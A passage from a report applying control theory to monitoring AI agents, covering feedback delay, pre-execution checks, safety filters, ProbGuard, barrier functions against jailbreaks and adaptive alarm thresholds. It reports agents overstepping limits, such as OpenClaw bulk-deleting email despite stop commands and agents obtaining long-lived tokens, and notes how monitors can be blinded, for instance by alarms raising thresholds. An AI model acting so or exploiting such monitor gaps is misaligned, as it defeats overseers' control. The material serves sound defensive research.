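The tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is larger than the angle itself in radians. The left side is therefore greater than 1, and the equation has a solution in this range only if p·d is less than 1. When p·d is less than 1, the loop is stable for any k between p and p/cos(ωd).

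| p·d | Values of k that stabilise the loop |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | p to 7.2p |
| 0.5 | p to 2.5p |
| 0.8 | p to 1.4p |
| 1 or more | None |

The doubling time is ln(2)/p, or 0.69/p, so p·d < 1 means the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. If the faulty jobs double every ten minutes, the reports can be at most 14 minutes old. A loop with the 62-minute delay from the budget could regulate only problems that take at least 43 minutes to double. In practice, the doubling time would have to be longer, because close to the limit almost any error in choosing k makes the loop unstable.

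The limit applies to corrections proportional to a single old reading. A controller that has the value of p and a record of its past corrections can calculate the present value of x and base its next correction on that. In theory this works for any delay, but the calculation multiplies any error in the old reading by e^(p·d).

Nobody has measured p for a misbehaving agent, and it may not be constant. In the Hugging Face attack, recorded actions rose from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July, then fell to 3,892 the next day. Exponential growth is a reasonable model for the phase in which each stolen credential leads to more credentials, but not for a whole attack.

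Another classical limit applies even to stable systems. In the 1940s, Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, studied the factor S by which a feedback loop multiplies disturbances at each frequency. For a stable linear system whose response fades quickly enough at high frequencies, the logarithm of the size of S adds up to zero over all frequencies. This result, called Bode's sensitivity integral, means that a loop that halves disturbances over one range of frequencies must double them over an equally wide range, or amplify them by 7% over a range ten times as wide. If the system is unstable without control, the amplification outweighs the reduction. Delay makes the trade-off worse because it narrows the range of frequencies in which the loop can respond.

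Bode's integral doesn't apply directly to agents. It requires a linear system that behaves the same way at all times, so that an engineer can analyse each frequency separately. An agent that reads an error message and changes its plan is neither linear nor constant over time, and blocking an upload isn't a small correction proportional to an error. Tuning a monitor to react quickly to sudden attacks may well make it worse at handling slow ones, but Bode's integral doesn't prove that it must.

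### Stopping an agent instead of regulating it

The limit of 1.44 doubling times applies to a loop that keeps the agent running while correcting the problem. A company can also stop the agent, which works after any delay if it ends whatever is spreading the damage, but the damage keeps growing until then. If the damage doubles every ten minutes, it grows by a factor of about 74 during the 62-minute delay and 1.15 during the two-minute delay of an automatic pause.

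Many kinds of damage grow in proportion to the delay. At 40 megabytes per step, an agent would copy about 97 gigabytes in 62 minutes and 3 gigabytes in two minutes. Even two minutes is long enough for it to copy a customer database of ordinary size.

A stop can also fail to take effect. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, said an open-source agent called OpenClaw began bulk-deleting email from her inbox. According to The Tech Portal, it kept going despite her commands to stop until she killed its processes on her computer. The attackers' software at Hugging Face restarted itself across eleven machines. Agents inside OpenAI obtained access tokens valid for a year, so ending a session would not have ended the access. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and reported all work with the model family shut down by the 23rd, but found another copy in use and shut it down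 on the 29th. If nobody has a list of what to switch off, the delay in the last line of a delay budget can be much longer than a minute.

### Checking an action before it happens

Feedback can correct an error only if a later action can restore the system. If the coding agent deletes the billing database and there is no backup, no such action exists. Even a monitor with no delay would be too late, because the first signal of the deletion arrives when the damage is complete. The only safeguard is to check the command before the harness runs it.

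Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on preparation. If the database is backed up every hour, deleting it loses at most an hour of data. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but a company can't make its customers' stolen medical histories private again.

The check has to be outside the agent. Yue had told OpenClaw to ask for confirmation before acting, but it deleted email anyway. Her instruction was only text in the agent's context. A harness that blocks deletions without her approval would not have depended on the agent following her instruction.

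OpenAI offers such a check in its coding product Codex. In "auto-review" mode, a second model reviews tool calls before they run if they need elevated permissions, and either blocks a risky call or asks the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on a set of the agents' sessions from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI's tests were preliminary and replayed sessions that had run without a reviewer. An agent might have tried something else after a call was blocked.

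Checking calls before they run slows the agent down, while monitoring in parallel means harm can happen before the check finishes. The table compares the two methods for a session of 200 calls, which takes about five minutes at 1.53 seconds per call. The assumed checking time is two seconds for an automatic check and five minutes for a person.

| Arrangement | Time added to the session | Exposure |
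| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor every call in parallel | None | The call itself, and one or two more before the verdict |
| Check every call before it runs | 6 minutes 40 seconds | None, if the check recognises the danger |
| Check the riskiest 5% before they run, and monitor the rest in parallel | 20 seconds | None for the calls held, as in the first row for the others |
| Have a person approve the riskiest 5%, and monitor the rest in parallel | 50 minutes | The same |

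Holding every call until it has been checked more than doubles the length of the session. Holding only the riskiest calls adds about 7%, which seems worthwhile, but it depends on recognising those calls beforehand. A deletion inside a script with a harmless name would be checked while the script ran, instead of being held.

A check before execution can use only the evidence available at that moment, so it suits actions that are dangerous in themselves. A parallel monitor can collect more evidence and detect a gradual change, provided the early steps do no lasting harm. A smaller drawback of holding a call is that other processes keep running while the agent waits. A database command that was safe when the agent proposed it may no longer be safe when someone approves it five minutes later.

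### Late corrections that overshoot

Delay can cause trouble even when the problem doesn't grow. Suppose a company limits how many commands per hour the coding agent may run without approval, and the limit is 10 too high. Every hour, an engineer reads how far off the limit was and corrects it by that amount. The table shows the remaining error each hour, which is positive when the limit is too high and negative when it is too low.

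| Age of the engineer's data | Hour 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour old | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 hours old | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 hours old, quarter-size corrections | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.3 | −1.4 | −1.3 |

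When the data is one hour old, the engineer keeps tightening and loosening the limit forever. The swings get larger if the data is two hours old, even though each correction would have been exactly right had the data been current. If she makes each correction a quarter of the size, the limit settles, but it stays too loose for several hours.

A company that switches between a loose and a strict setting can't make smaller corrections, so it needs other ways to avoid oscillation. One is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for tightening and loosening, such as the 0.7 and 0.5 in Modgil's recommended alarm. If the company switched permissions at those thresholds, the strict setting would last at least 73 seconds, the time Modgil's simplest score needs to fall from 0.7 to 0.5. But two errors in a row could then immediately bring back the strict setting.

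A minimum dwell time prevents this by requiring the company to keep each setting for longer than the total delay in the loop, so that it can see the effect of one change before making the next. For safety, the requirement should probably apply only to loosening. The company can then tighten at once when an attack begins, and every cycle still includes the waiting time.

### A shared budget for adaptation, switching and delay

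Eslami and Yu prove that hysteresis alone can guarantee a dwell time, meaning a minimum time between switches. If the score must fall from h to −h before the controller switches back, and it never changes faster than M per second, at least 2h/M seconds pass between switches. A score that jumps, like Modgil's, doesn't meet the condition on the rate of change.

How long the dwell time has to be depends on what else is happening in the loop. Eslami and Yu follow a quantity V that measures how far the system is from its target, much as stored energy measures how far a pendulum is from rest. In each mode, V shrinks at a rate of at least γ if nothing else changes. Adaptation and delay slow the shrinking, and each switch can multiply V by up to ν. For a system with all three, the stability condition is

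γ > L·ρ + β·τ + ln(ν)/T

Here ρ is the fastest rate of adaptation, τ the longest total delay, and T the average time between switches. L and β measure how sensitive V is to adaptation and delay. The full version adds terms for agents that revise their goals or rearrange their own workflow. Eslami and Yu describe γ as a stability budget that all these mechanisms share, so a system that adapts faster or responds later must switch less often.

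Their simulation uses γ = 0.609 per second, ν = 2.2 and β = 2.5. Without adaptation, these values give the following limits:

| Total delay | Shortest safe average time between switches |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.3 seconds |
| 0.1 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 0.2 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| 0.25 seconds | None guaranteed |

The simulated system had two modes, each stable by itself, but became unstable when it switched between them too often. Without delay, the minimum time between switches needed for stability was close to the predicted 1.3 seconds (the paper gives both 1.2 and 1.35), and it rose as the delay increased. The test of all three mechanisms together is less informative because it compared one run well within the budget with another in which the adaptation term alone was 2.8, more than four times the whole budget of 0.609.

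The proof assumes that every mode is stable on its own, that V shrinks at a known rate, and that adaptation and delay have known upper limits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that exceeds the budget may still be stable. The simulations cover only small systems with two physical variables, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the assumptions may be hard to verify for language models. For the coding agent, the modes might be its normal permissions, its restricted permissions and a pause, but nobody knows whether its behaviour settles down under any of them, or how fast. The numbers therefore don't apply to the agent, but the advice to change settings less often when data arrive late probably does.

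Eslami and Yu also point out that the terms of the budget may belong to different agents, none of which can check the condition alone. A company can have the same problem if one team chooses how long the monitor waits for evidence, another how quickly someone reviews an alarm, and a third how often permissions change. Each choice can look reasonable to the team that makes it while the total exceeds the budget.

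## Predicting harm and correcting the agent's actions

A check before execution catches actions that are dangerous in themselves. Other actions do no damage when the agent takes them but leave it with no way to avoid damage later. Suppose the coding agent starts an uninterruptible database migration that needs more disk space than the server has left. The command is permitted and nothing breaks for an hour, but the disk will fill up whatever the agent does next. A monitor that checks each action separately approves the command, and blocking later actions can't prevent the failure.

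### Safe sets and safety values

Control engineers work out the situations from which a system can still avoid harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) applies this idea to language-model agents. In one test, a shopping agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget and can remove only a few items before checkout.

In a version small enough to work out by hand, the cart holds items at $25, $20, $20, $16 and $8, or $89 in total, and the agent can remove two of them. The margin to failure measures how far the system is from failing, and a negative margin means that it has failed. Here the margin is $50 minus the total at checkout.

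The safety value V is the best achievable worst margin:

V(s) = max over all ways of acting ( min over all future times of the margin )

For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle, so V is the car's smallest distance from any obstacle along its best route. In the shopping example, only the total at checkout matters, so V is the margin left after the best possible removals. The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero, which means at least one sequence of actions avoids failure.

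Engineers can calculate V by working backwards from the end. When one removal is left, the best choice is always the most expensive item. This gives the following values for the first removal.

| First item removed | Total afterwards | Lowest possible total at checkout | Best achievable margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25 | $64 | $44 | +$6 |
| $20 | $69 | $44 | +$6 |
| $16 | $73 | $48 | +$2 |
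| $8 | $81 | $56 | −$6 |

Removing the $8 item lowers the total, so a check on that action alone would not flag it. But the removal takes the cart out of the safe set, because even the best second removal leaves the total $6 over budget.

An agent in a safe state can still avoid harm, but it may not do so. Removing two items brings the total under $50 for only four of the ten possible pairs, so an agent that chose a pair at random would succeed 40% of the time. The safety value of +$6 is based on the best possible behaviour, and the 40% on how this agent would behave. Researchers have built monitors on both kinds of prediction.

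### Estimating risk from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) predicts harm from how the agent usually behaves. In one example, a household robot starts boiling water and then leaves to fetch a package from the porch. Under the safety rule, the robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for the rule, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is one state. A program then counts how often past runs moved from each state to each other state. In Wang and colleagues' example, 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen ended with the stove on, a probability of about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends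 only on the present one. The program can add one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that a rare event missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.

Suppose the counts give these probabilities for each step while the stove is on:

| From | To kitchen, stove on | To away under 10 minutes | To stove off | To away 10 minutes or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
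| Kitchen, stove on | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Away under 10 minutes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

Let k be the probability of ever breaking the rule if the robot is now in the kitchen, and a the same probability if it is away. If turning the stove off ends the task, then

k = 0.5·k + 0.25·a

a = 0.4·k + 0.5·a + 0.1

The first equation gives k = 0.5·a. Putting this into the second gives 0.3·a = 0.1, so a is 1/3 and k is 1/6. The robot therefore has a 67% chance of staying safe when it is away and an 83% chance when it is in the kitchen.

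ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on, which makes cooking impossible. At 0.7, it intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen. At 0.5, it does nothing until the robot has broken the rule.

The example also shows a weakness. The chain assigns the same 33% risk to a robot that left one minute ago and to one that left nine minutes ago, because both are in the same state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that states defined too coarsely can leave out history that matters. For traffic rules with a deadline, they add a countdown to the state.

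### How well the predictions worked

In the paper, due to appear at the software engineering conference ASE in October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in two domains. One is driving, with Baidu's Apollo software, which contains no language model. They learned a chain from 30 runs in each scenario and measured how long before a collision or traffic violation the monitor raised an alarm. The monitor gave some warning in all seven scenarios.

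| Threshold on the chance of staying safe | Average warning, by scenario | False-alarm rate on safe runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

At the threshold that gave the longest warnings, the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so those warnings are of little use. At 0.3, the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

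The other domain is a simulated household, where an agent built on GPT-4o-mini carried out tasks from a safety benchmark. When the monitor predicted trouble, it either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning listed the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The agent then chose its own next action.

| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
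| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but also more than four fifths of the useful work. When warned instead, the agent completed about as many tasks as under the loosest stopping rule, with half as many unsafe runs. But an agent may ignore a warning, as OpenClaw ignored Summer Yue's instruction.

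The monitor adds little delay. Calculating a probability took 430 milliseconds in the household test, but the chain doesn't change during a run, so a program can calculate the probability for every state beforehand and look it up when needed. This reduced the delay to less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states. In the driving test, the delay was about 100 milliseconds.

The probabilities are rough. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs, but they calculate that the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. That guarantee would cover only sampling error, so the probabilities could still be wrong if the states were poorly chosen.

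### A filter that replaces unsafe actions

ProbGuard predicts harm but leaves the correction to someone else. Pandya and colleagues derive the prediction and the correction from the same number. For each action a that the agent might take in state s, they define Q(s, a) as the worst margin that will follow if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible:

Q(s, a) = min( margin in the next state, V of the next state )

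The safety value V(s) is the highest Q among the available actions. The last column of the table above contains the Q values for the shopping example. They supply all three parts of what engineers call a safety filter.

| Part | What it does | If the agent proposes removing the $8 item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | Finds Q for the proposed action | Q is −$6 |
| Fallback | Picks the action with the highest Q | Remove the $25 item, with a Q of +$6 |
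| Switching rule | Runs the agent's action if its Q is positive, and the fallback's otherwise | The $25 item goes instead |

If the agent proposes removing the $16 item, the filter allows it, even though the fallback's choice would leave a larger margin. The user may have good reasons to want the $25 item. In theory, such a filter intervenes only when the agent's action would make failure unavoidable.

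Realistic tasks have too many states to store in a table, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, to estimate Q from a written description of the situation. It learned by trial and error in a simulator that supplied the true margin after each action. The filter doesn't need access to the agent's weights, so the same one can guard different agents. Training took 66 hours for driving and 150 hours for shopping, each on a single consumer graphics card.

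In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles towards a goal. At each step, a model receives a description of the car's position and steers left, right or straight ahead. Pandya and colleagues first let the fallbacks drive the whole way.

| Who drives | Reached the goal | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Filter that reads a text description | 77.3% | 18.8% |
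| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, prompted to act as a filter | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted in the same way | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The small trained model performed nearly as well as the filter with perfect information, which failed in 13.2% of runs, presumably because a crash was already unavoidable from some starting positions. The comparison with the two untrained models is less informative now because they are more than a year old and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

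The monitor was much better at recognising safe actions than unsafe ones. It correctly approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback recovered, but it also approved 44% of the actions after which its fallback failed. Its true-negative rate, the share of unsafe actions it rated as unsafe, was therefore only 56%.

Pandya and colleagues explain that the filter overestimates its fallback's ability to recover. In the shopping example, the monitor would let the agent remove the $16 item because a perfect fallback would then remove the $25 item, bringing the total to $48. The actual fallback would remove a $20 item instead, and the cart would reach checkout at $53. Intervening when the monitor's estimate falls below some positive threshold, instead of at zero, would leave room for such mistakes but cause more interruptions.

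### Why detection alone helped little

Most existing guardrails detect unsafe actions and block them. Pandya and colleagues compared their filter with this approach by training a classifier to predict whether a proposed steering command would cause a crash in the next step. Their classifier was modelled on Llama Guard, which is widely used to detect unsafe text. The simulation stopped when the classifier flagged a command.

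The classifier had the lowest failure rate in the test, but only because the simulation allowed it to stop a car that had no brakes. The agents reached the goal no more often with it than without it. The researchers then combined the classifier with separately trained fallbacks, but the success rate still didn't improve much. One of these fallbacks, trained on the choices of the filter that has access to the true state, had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way.

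A good fallback was of so little use here because the classifier flags a crash too late for any fallback to steer clear. On the scale of the written descriptions, the car travels 5 metres between decisions, its tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres, and each obstacle has a radius of 10 metres. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle can clear it only if the centre of its turning circle is at least 12 + 10 = 22 metres from the obstacle's centre. By Pythagoras, it must start turning at least √(22² − 12²) = 18.4 metres from the obstacle's centre, or 8.4 metres from its edge. The classifier flags a crash only when it is one step away, which is within the last 5 metres.

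A monitor trained together with its fallback can learn how early the fallback needs to take over to leave time for recovery. The filter's true-negative rate shows that this timing is hard to learn exactly, but the filter still got more cars to the goal than any of the alternatives with each of the three Llama models it guarded.

Refusing to act is safe only if nothing gets worse while the agent does nothing. Refusal works well for many of a coding agent's actions. For example, when the harness blocks the upload of the customer archive, the records stay where they are. But the car keeps moving and the water keeps boiling during a refusal, and a shopping agent that refuses to remove anything reaches checkout with an $89 cart. Refusal is also unsafe for a coding agent that has disabled the old billing job but not yet started the new one, so the company needs a fallback that finishes the switch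 or reverses it.

### Shopping carts and a simulated driver

The full shopping test used carts of up to ten items, of which the agent could remove five. Pandya and colleagues tried only eight starting carts. The filter stayed within budget on seven of them (87.5%), compared with five (62.5%) for the same model without the training. GPT-4o, without special training, also managed seven. Since the best strategy is to remove the five most expensive items, a short program could have solved every cart that could be brought within budget. The test shows that a small model can learn this strategy from the text of a web page, but it provides little evidence about harder tasks.

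In another test, the filter could only give advice. A language model played a human driver, and the filter sent it a sentence of advice whenever its intended steering looked unsafe. The advice raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 44.9% to 64.2% and cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. The filter gave advice in 62.1% of steps, which would exhaust most human drivers.

A second simulated driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise did something else. Its success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, with the filter intervening in 72.4% of steps. The test used no human drivers, and it measured only how well the filter timed and worded its advice, because the researchers gave it the correct steering direction in both cases.

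Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that their filter keeps an agent safe. Engineers can give stronger guarantees when they have verified the fallback separately.

### Limiting how fast a margin may shrink

To calculate a safety value, an engineer or a training program has to look ahead over many possible sequences of actions. A control barrier function avoids this by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. Let h be a function that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The usual rule is

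dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so a system that starts inside the safe set never leaves it.

For an agent that acts in steps, the rule becomes h(next) ≥ (1 − α)·h(now), with α between 0 and 1. Suppose the coding agent has $100 left to spend on cloud servers and α is 0.2. It may spend at most $20 in the next step. If it spends the maximum each time, the limit falls to $16, then $12.80, and after ten steps it still has about $11.

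Under the formal condition in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a margin qualifies only if every state in the safe set has an available input that satisfies the rule. For the simulated car, the distance to an obstacle doesn't meet this condition. When the car is six metres from an obstacle straight ahead, the distance is still positive, but steering changes the car's direction only gradually and can't slow its approach at once. A valid margin would also have to account for the car's heading.

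Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to text generation in *BarrierSteer*. Nobody can write down which of a model's activations are safe, so they train a small neural network, b, to give positive values for activations from harmless answers and negative values for those from harmful ones. Their program checks b at every token the model writes. If b is negative, the rule requires it to grow, because −α·b is then positive. The program calculates the smallest change to the activations that satisfies the rule, and the model continues from the corrected activations. The calculation takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token.

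Tests of the method covered four small models and nine ways of tricking a model into giving harmful answers. They also included an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model.

| Model | Success of the nine attacks, before and after | Success of the adaptive attack, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% |
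| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% |

The training data came from the same nine attacks, though with different harmful requests. It did not include the adaptive attack, which still succeeded in more than half of the attempts on Gemma.

Tran and colleagues report that the models remain about as useful as before. Most of their figures support this, but Qwen's score on a mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Stronger corrections reduced usefulness further. With α a hundred times larger, the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen in only 2.7% of attempts, but the model wrongly refused 76.9% of harmless requests, up from 27.6% without the method. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

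The method's guarantee depends on b having learned the right boundary, and it covers activations, not the text the model writes. The method also shares the limitation of a one-step check, because it corrects each token without looking ahead to the rest of the answer.

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) look further ahead, at whole conversations, in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*. In one of their examples, a user who claims to work for a fireworks company asks how the company makes fireworks, then how this differs from making a bomb, and finally for both production processes. The answer to the second question is acceptable in itself, but once it has been given, a plausible next question gets a harmful answer. At that point the conversation, like the cart without the $8 item, has already left the safe set, although it hasn't failed yet.

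Hu and colleagues' barrier function takes the worst prediction over all plausible next questions. The filter checks each question against the conversation so far and blocks it if the predicted answer is unsafe. They report that the filter balanced safety and helpfulness better than other defences on several models.

They train the filter on attack conversations, assuming that the attacker asks the worst possible questions. *TRACE* (2026), which compares another defence with the filter, notes that the training conversations came from four attack methods used against GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. The proof therefore doesn't cover a fifth method that works better. The filter also refuses dangerous questions instead of steering the conversation back to safety.

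### Tasks without a margin or a simulator

These methods are hard to use on office and coding tasks, mainly because the safety filter needs a measurable margin and must be trained in a simulator. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that simulators with reliable safety signals don't exist for many agent tasks.

Some risks of a coding agent have a natural margin. Cloud spending, free disk space and the age of the last backup are all numbers, and a company could limit how fast the agent uses up the margin in each. The rule "Keep customer data inside the company" has no such number. An agent that has compressed the archive but not sent it has leaked nothing, but its next command could leak the whole archive. The company could count the customer records the agent has read and treat a limit on that count as the edge of the safe set. But an agent repairing a billing job has to read invoices, so ordinary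 work would use up this margin.

A company could also build a simulator by copying its repository and storage, then let the agent practise there. The shopping filter needed 80,000 rounds of training for a task of five clicks. A realistic copy of the billing task would also have to simulate colleagues who reply to messages, outside services, and attackers who plant invoices. Each filter learns one fixed safety rule, so a new rule would require retraining.

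If the company has records of past runs, ProbGuard can work without a numerical margin or a simulator. An expert must still define the unsafe state, and the records must show how agents reach it. If one session in 1,000 is compromised, a sample of 30 sessions has a 97% chance of containing no attack. A chain built from such a sample would have no observed path from the planted invoice to the upload, and any risk calculated from it would come only from the counts that the program adds to avoid zeros.

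## Adjusting thresholds and permissions from monitoring data

Records of past sessions can also show whether the monitor's thresholds and permissions are right. The settings people choose first are rarely the best, so a company needs a second feedback loop around the one that checks individual actions. The inner loop takes seconds, while the outer loop runs more slowly and adjusts the inner loop's settings.

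If reviewers find that 19 of last week's 20 alarms about the coding agent concerned harmless uploads to a new supplier, the company might raise the alarm threshold. If auditors find an upload of customer data that set off no alarm, the company might lower the threshold or withdraw the agent's permission to upload. After a serious incident, it might return to an earlier version of the model, or cut the share of developers who can use the agent from 50% to 5%. Most of these decisions need human judgement, but a simple rule can adjust the threshold automatically.

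### Threshold adjustment as integral control

The rule needs a target rate α for false alarms and a small constant η. After each step of normal behaviour, it replaces the threshold h with

h + η · (alarm − α)

where alarm is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With η = 0.1 and a target of 1%, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.099 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.001, so one false alarm cancels out 99 quiet steps. If false alarms come more often than once in 100 steps, the threshold rises until they become rarer. If they come less often, it falls.

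Engineers call this integral control because the threshold depends on the sum of all past errors. Cruise control works in the same way on a hill, adding throttle for as long as the car is too slow. Over T steps with A false alarms, the changes in the threshold add up to

h(end) − h(start) = η · (A − α·T)

Dividing by η·T gives the false-alarm rate:

A/T = α + (h(end) − h(start)) / (η·T)

If the threshold stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the distribution of the scores.

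This can take a long time. If scores lie between 0 and B, the threshold can't vary by more than B + η. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives the resulting error for any window of W steps as (B + η)/(η·W). With B = 1 and η = 0.1, the error is 11/W.

| Window | Time at 1.53 seconds per step | Guaranteed range of the false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
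| 100 steps | 2.6 minutes | 0% to 12% |
| 1,000 steps | 26 minutes | 0% to 2.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 4.3 hours | 0.89% to 1.11% |

At η = 0.1, a single false alarm moves the threshold by a tenth of the whole scale. A smaller η makes the threshold steadier, but at η = 0.01 the same accuracy takes a window about nine times as long.

### Adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced a version of this rule for forecasts that come with a range, such as a temperature range meant to contain tomorrow's value 99% of the time. The method widens later ranges whenever the true value falls outside the range and narrows them slightly whenever it falls inside. For a monitor, the range is all scores up to the threshold, and a score above the threshold triggers an alarm.

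The method adjusts the threshold through a level, which is the share of past scores that should lie above the threshold. Suppose the level starts at the target of 1% and the constant is 0.005. Three alarms in a row lower the level to 0.505%, then 0.01%, then −0.485%. Since a share can't be negative, the method then treats the threshold as infinite. Each step without an alarm raises the level by only 0.005 percentage points, so no score can set off an alarm for the next 98 steps.

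The guarantee depends partly on these silent periods. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), it holds for any sequence of data, as long as nobody clips the level to keep it within sensible limits. Without clipping, three alarms can switch the monitor off for two and a half minutes, possibly during an attack, which a company is unlikely to want. But if the company caps the threshold to prevent this, the guarantee no longer applies.

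Even without a cap, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 consecutive steps and then stays silent for 9,900 has met its 1% target. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, based on how far the level is from its ideal value. Unlike earlier bounds of this kind, these don't require knowing the size of the shift in advance. They still don't guarantee that the alarm is right at any particular step.

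The guarantee also doesn't limit how much harm the monitor misses. A monitor that scored each step at random would still settle at one false alarm in 100 steps, and it would catch only about one bad step in 100.

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) extends the method with the three terms of a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard controller in industry. The first term responds to the latest error and the second to the sum of past errors. The third uses a forecast of the next score, so if the billing job always produces high scores at the end of the month, the threshold can rise beforehand. The paper calls the basic threshold rule proportional control because each change in the threshold is proportional to the latest error. This section calls the same rule integral control because those changes add up, so the threshold itself depends on the sum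 of past errors.

A PID controller has more settings to choose, and they affect how it responds when conditions change. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) therefore combines several controllers with different settings.

### A simulation with networked agents

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) combines CUSUM with a threshold of this kind. The monitor adjusts the threshold after every step and resets CUSUM's total after each alarm. The constant equals t^(−0.6) at step t, so it shrinks to about 0.016 at step 1,000 and 0.001 at step 100,000.

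Under one theorem, the long-run false-alarm rate equals the target if the distribution of normal scores eventually stops changing. The shrinking constant relies on the same assumption. If normal behaviour changed at step 100,000, the threshold would adjust a hundred times more slowly than with a fixed constant of 0.1.

A second theorem concerns what happens after an alarm. The system identifies the agents most responsible and subtracts a penalty λ from their rewards for H steps. If g is the most an attacker can gain, the theorem limits the long-run share of steps with violations to

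α·H / (λ·H − g)

This limit is hard to accept as it stands. If the penalties only just exceed the attacker's gain, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which constrains nothing. If the target alarm rate α approaches zero, the limit does too, which would imply that a monitor that never raises an alarm prevents every violation. The proof also assumes, without argument, that violations stay within bounds between interventions.

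The experiments used simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. In one game, they requested shares of a limited resource, and a violation was a greedy request. In the other, they contributed to a common fund, and a violation was a contribution below the minimum. Groups of 10, 50 or 100 agents played for 2,000 steps, and in some runs up to 10% of them turned malicious at step 200. There were 87,480 runs in total, including repetitions and comparison methods.

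The full system reduced violations in 96% of the 324 settings, by a median of 11.9%, with almost no change in total reward. The median delay in detecting malicious agents was 71 steps (one passage in the paper gives nine, which doesn't match the results). The figures below are for 50 agents sharing a resource, with no malicious agents.

| Version of the system | Violation ratio |
| --- | --- |
| No monitoring | 0.754 |
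| Detector only | 0.754 |
| Penalties only | 0.754 |
| Patches only | 0.627 |
| Full system | 0.626 |
| Full system without identifying who is responsible | 0.754 |
| Fixed limit on every request | 0 |

A patch is a small add-on that suppresses an agent's forbidden actions. Patches produced nearly all the improvement, and the penalties in the second theorem had no visible effect. The fixed limit prevented every violation and gave the highest total reward. This isn't surprising, because a program can recognise a violation in this game from a single number. The benefit shrank in larger groups, to 1.5% with 500 agents and no attackers.

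The simulations show that acting on the right agents helps. They don't test the threshold rule, because Alqithami didn't compare the adjustable threshold with a fixed one or report a measured false-alarm rate.

### Late and missing labels

The threshold rule is meant to count only false alarms, so someone has to decide which alarms were false. If the company counts every alarm, an attack that sets off 20 alarms raises the threshold by about 2 and makes the next attack harder to detect.

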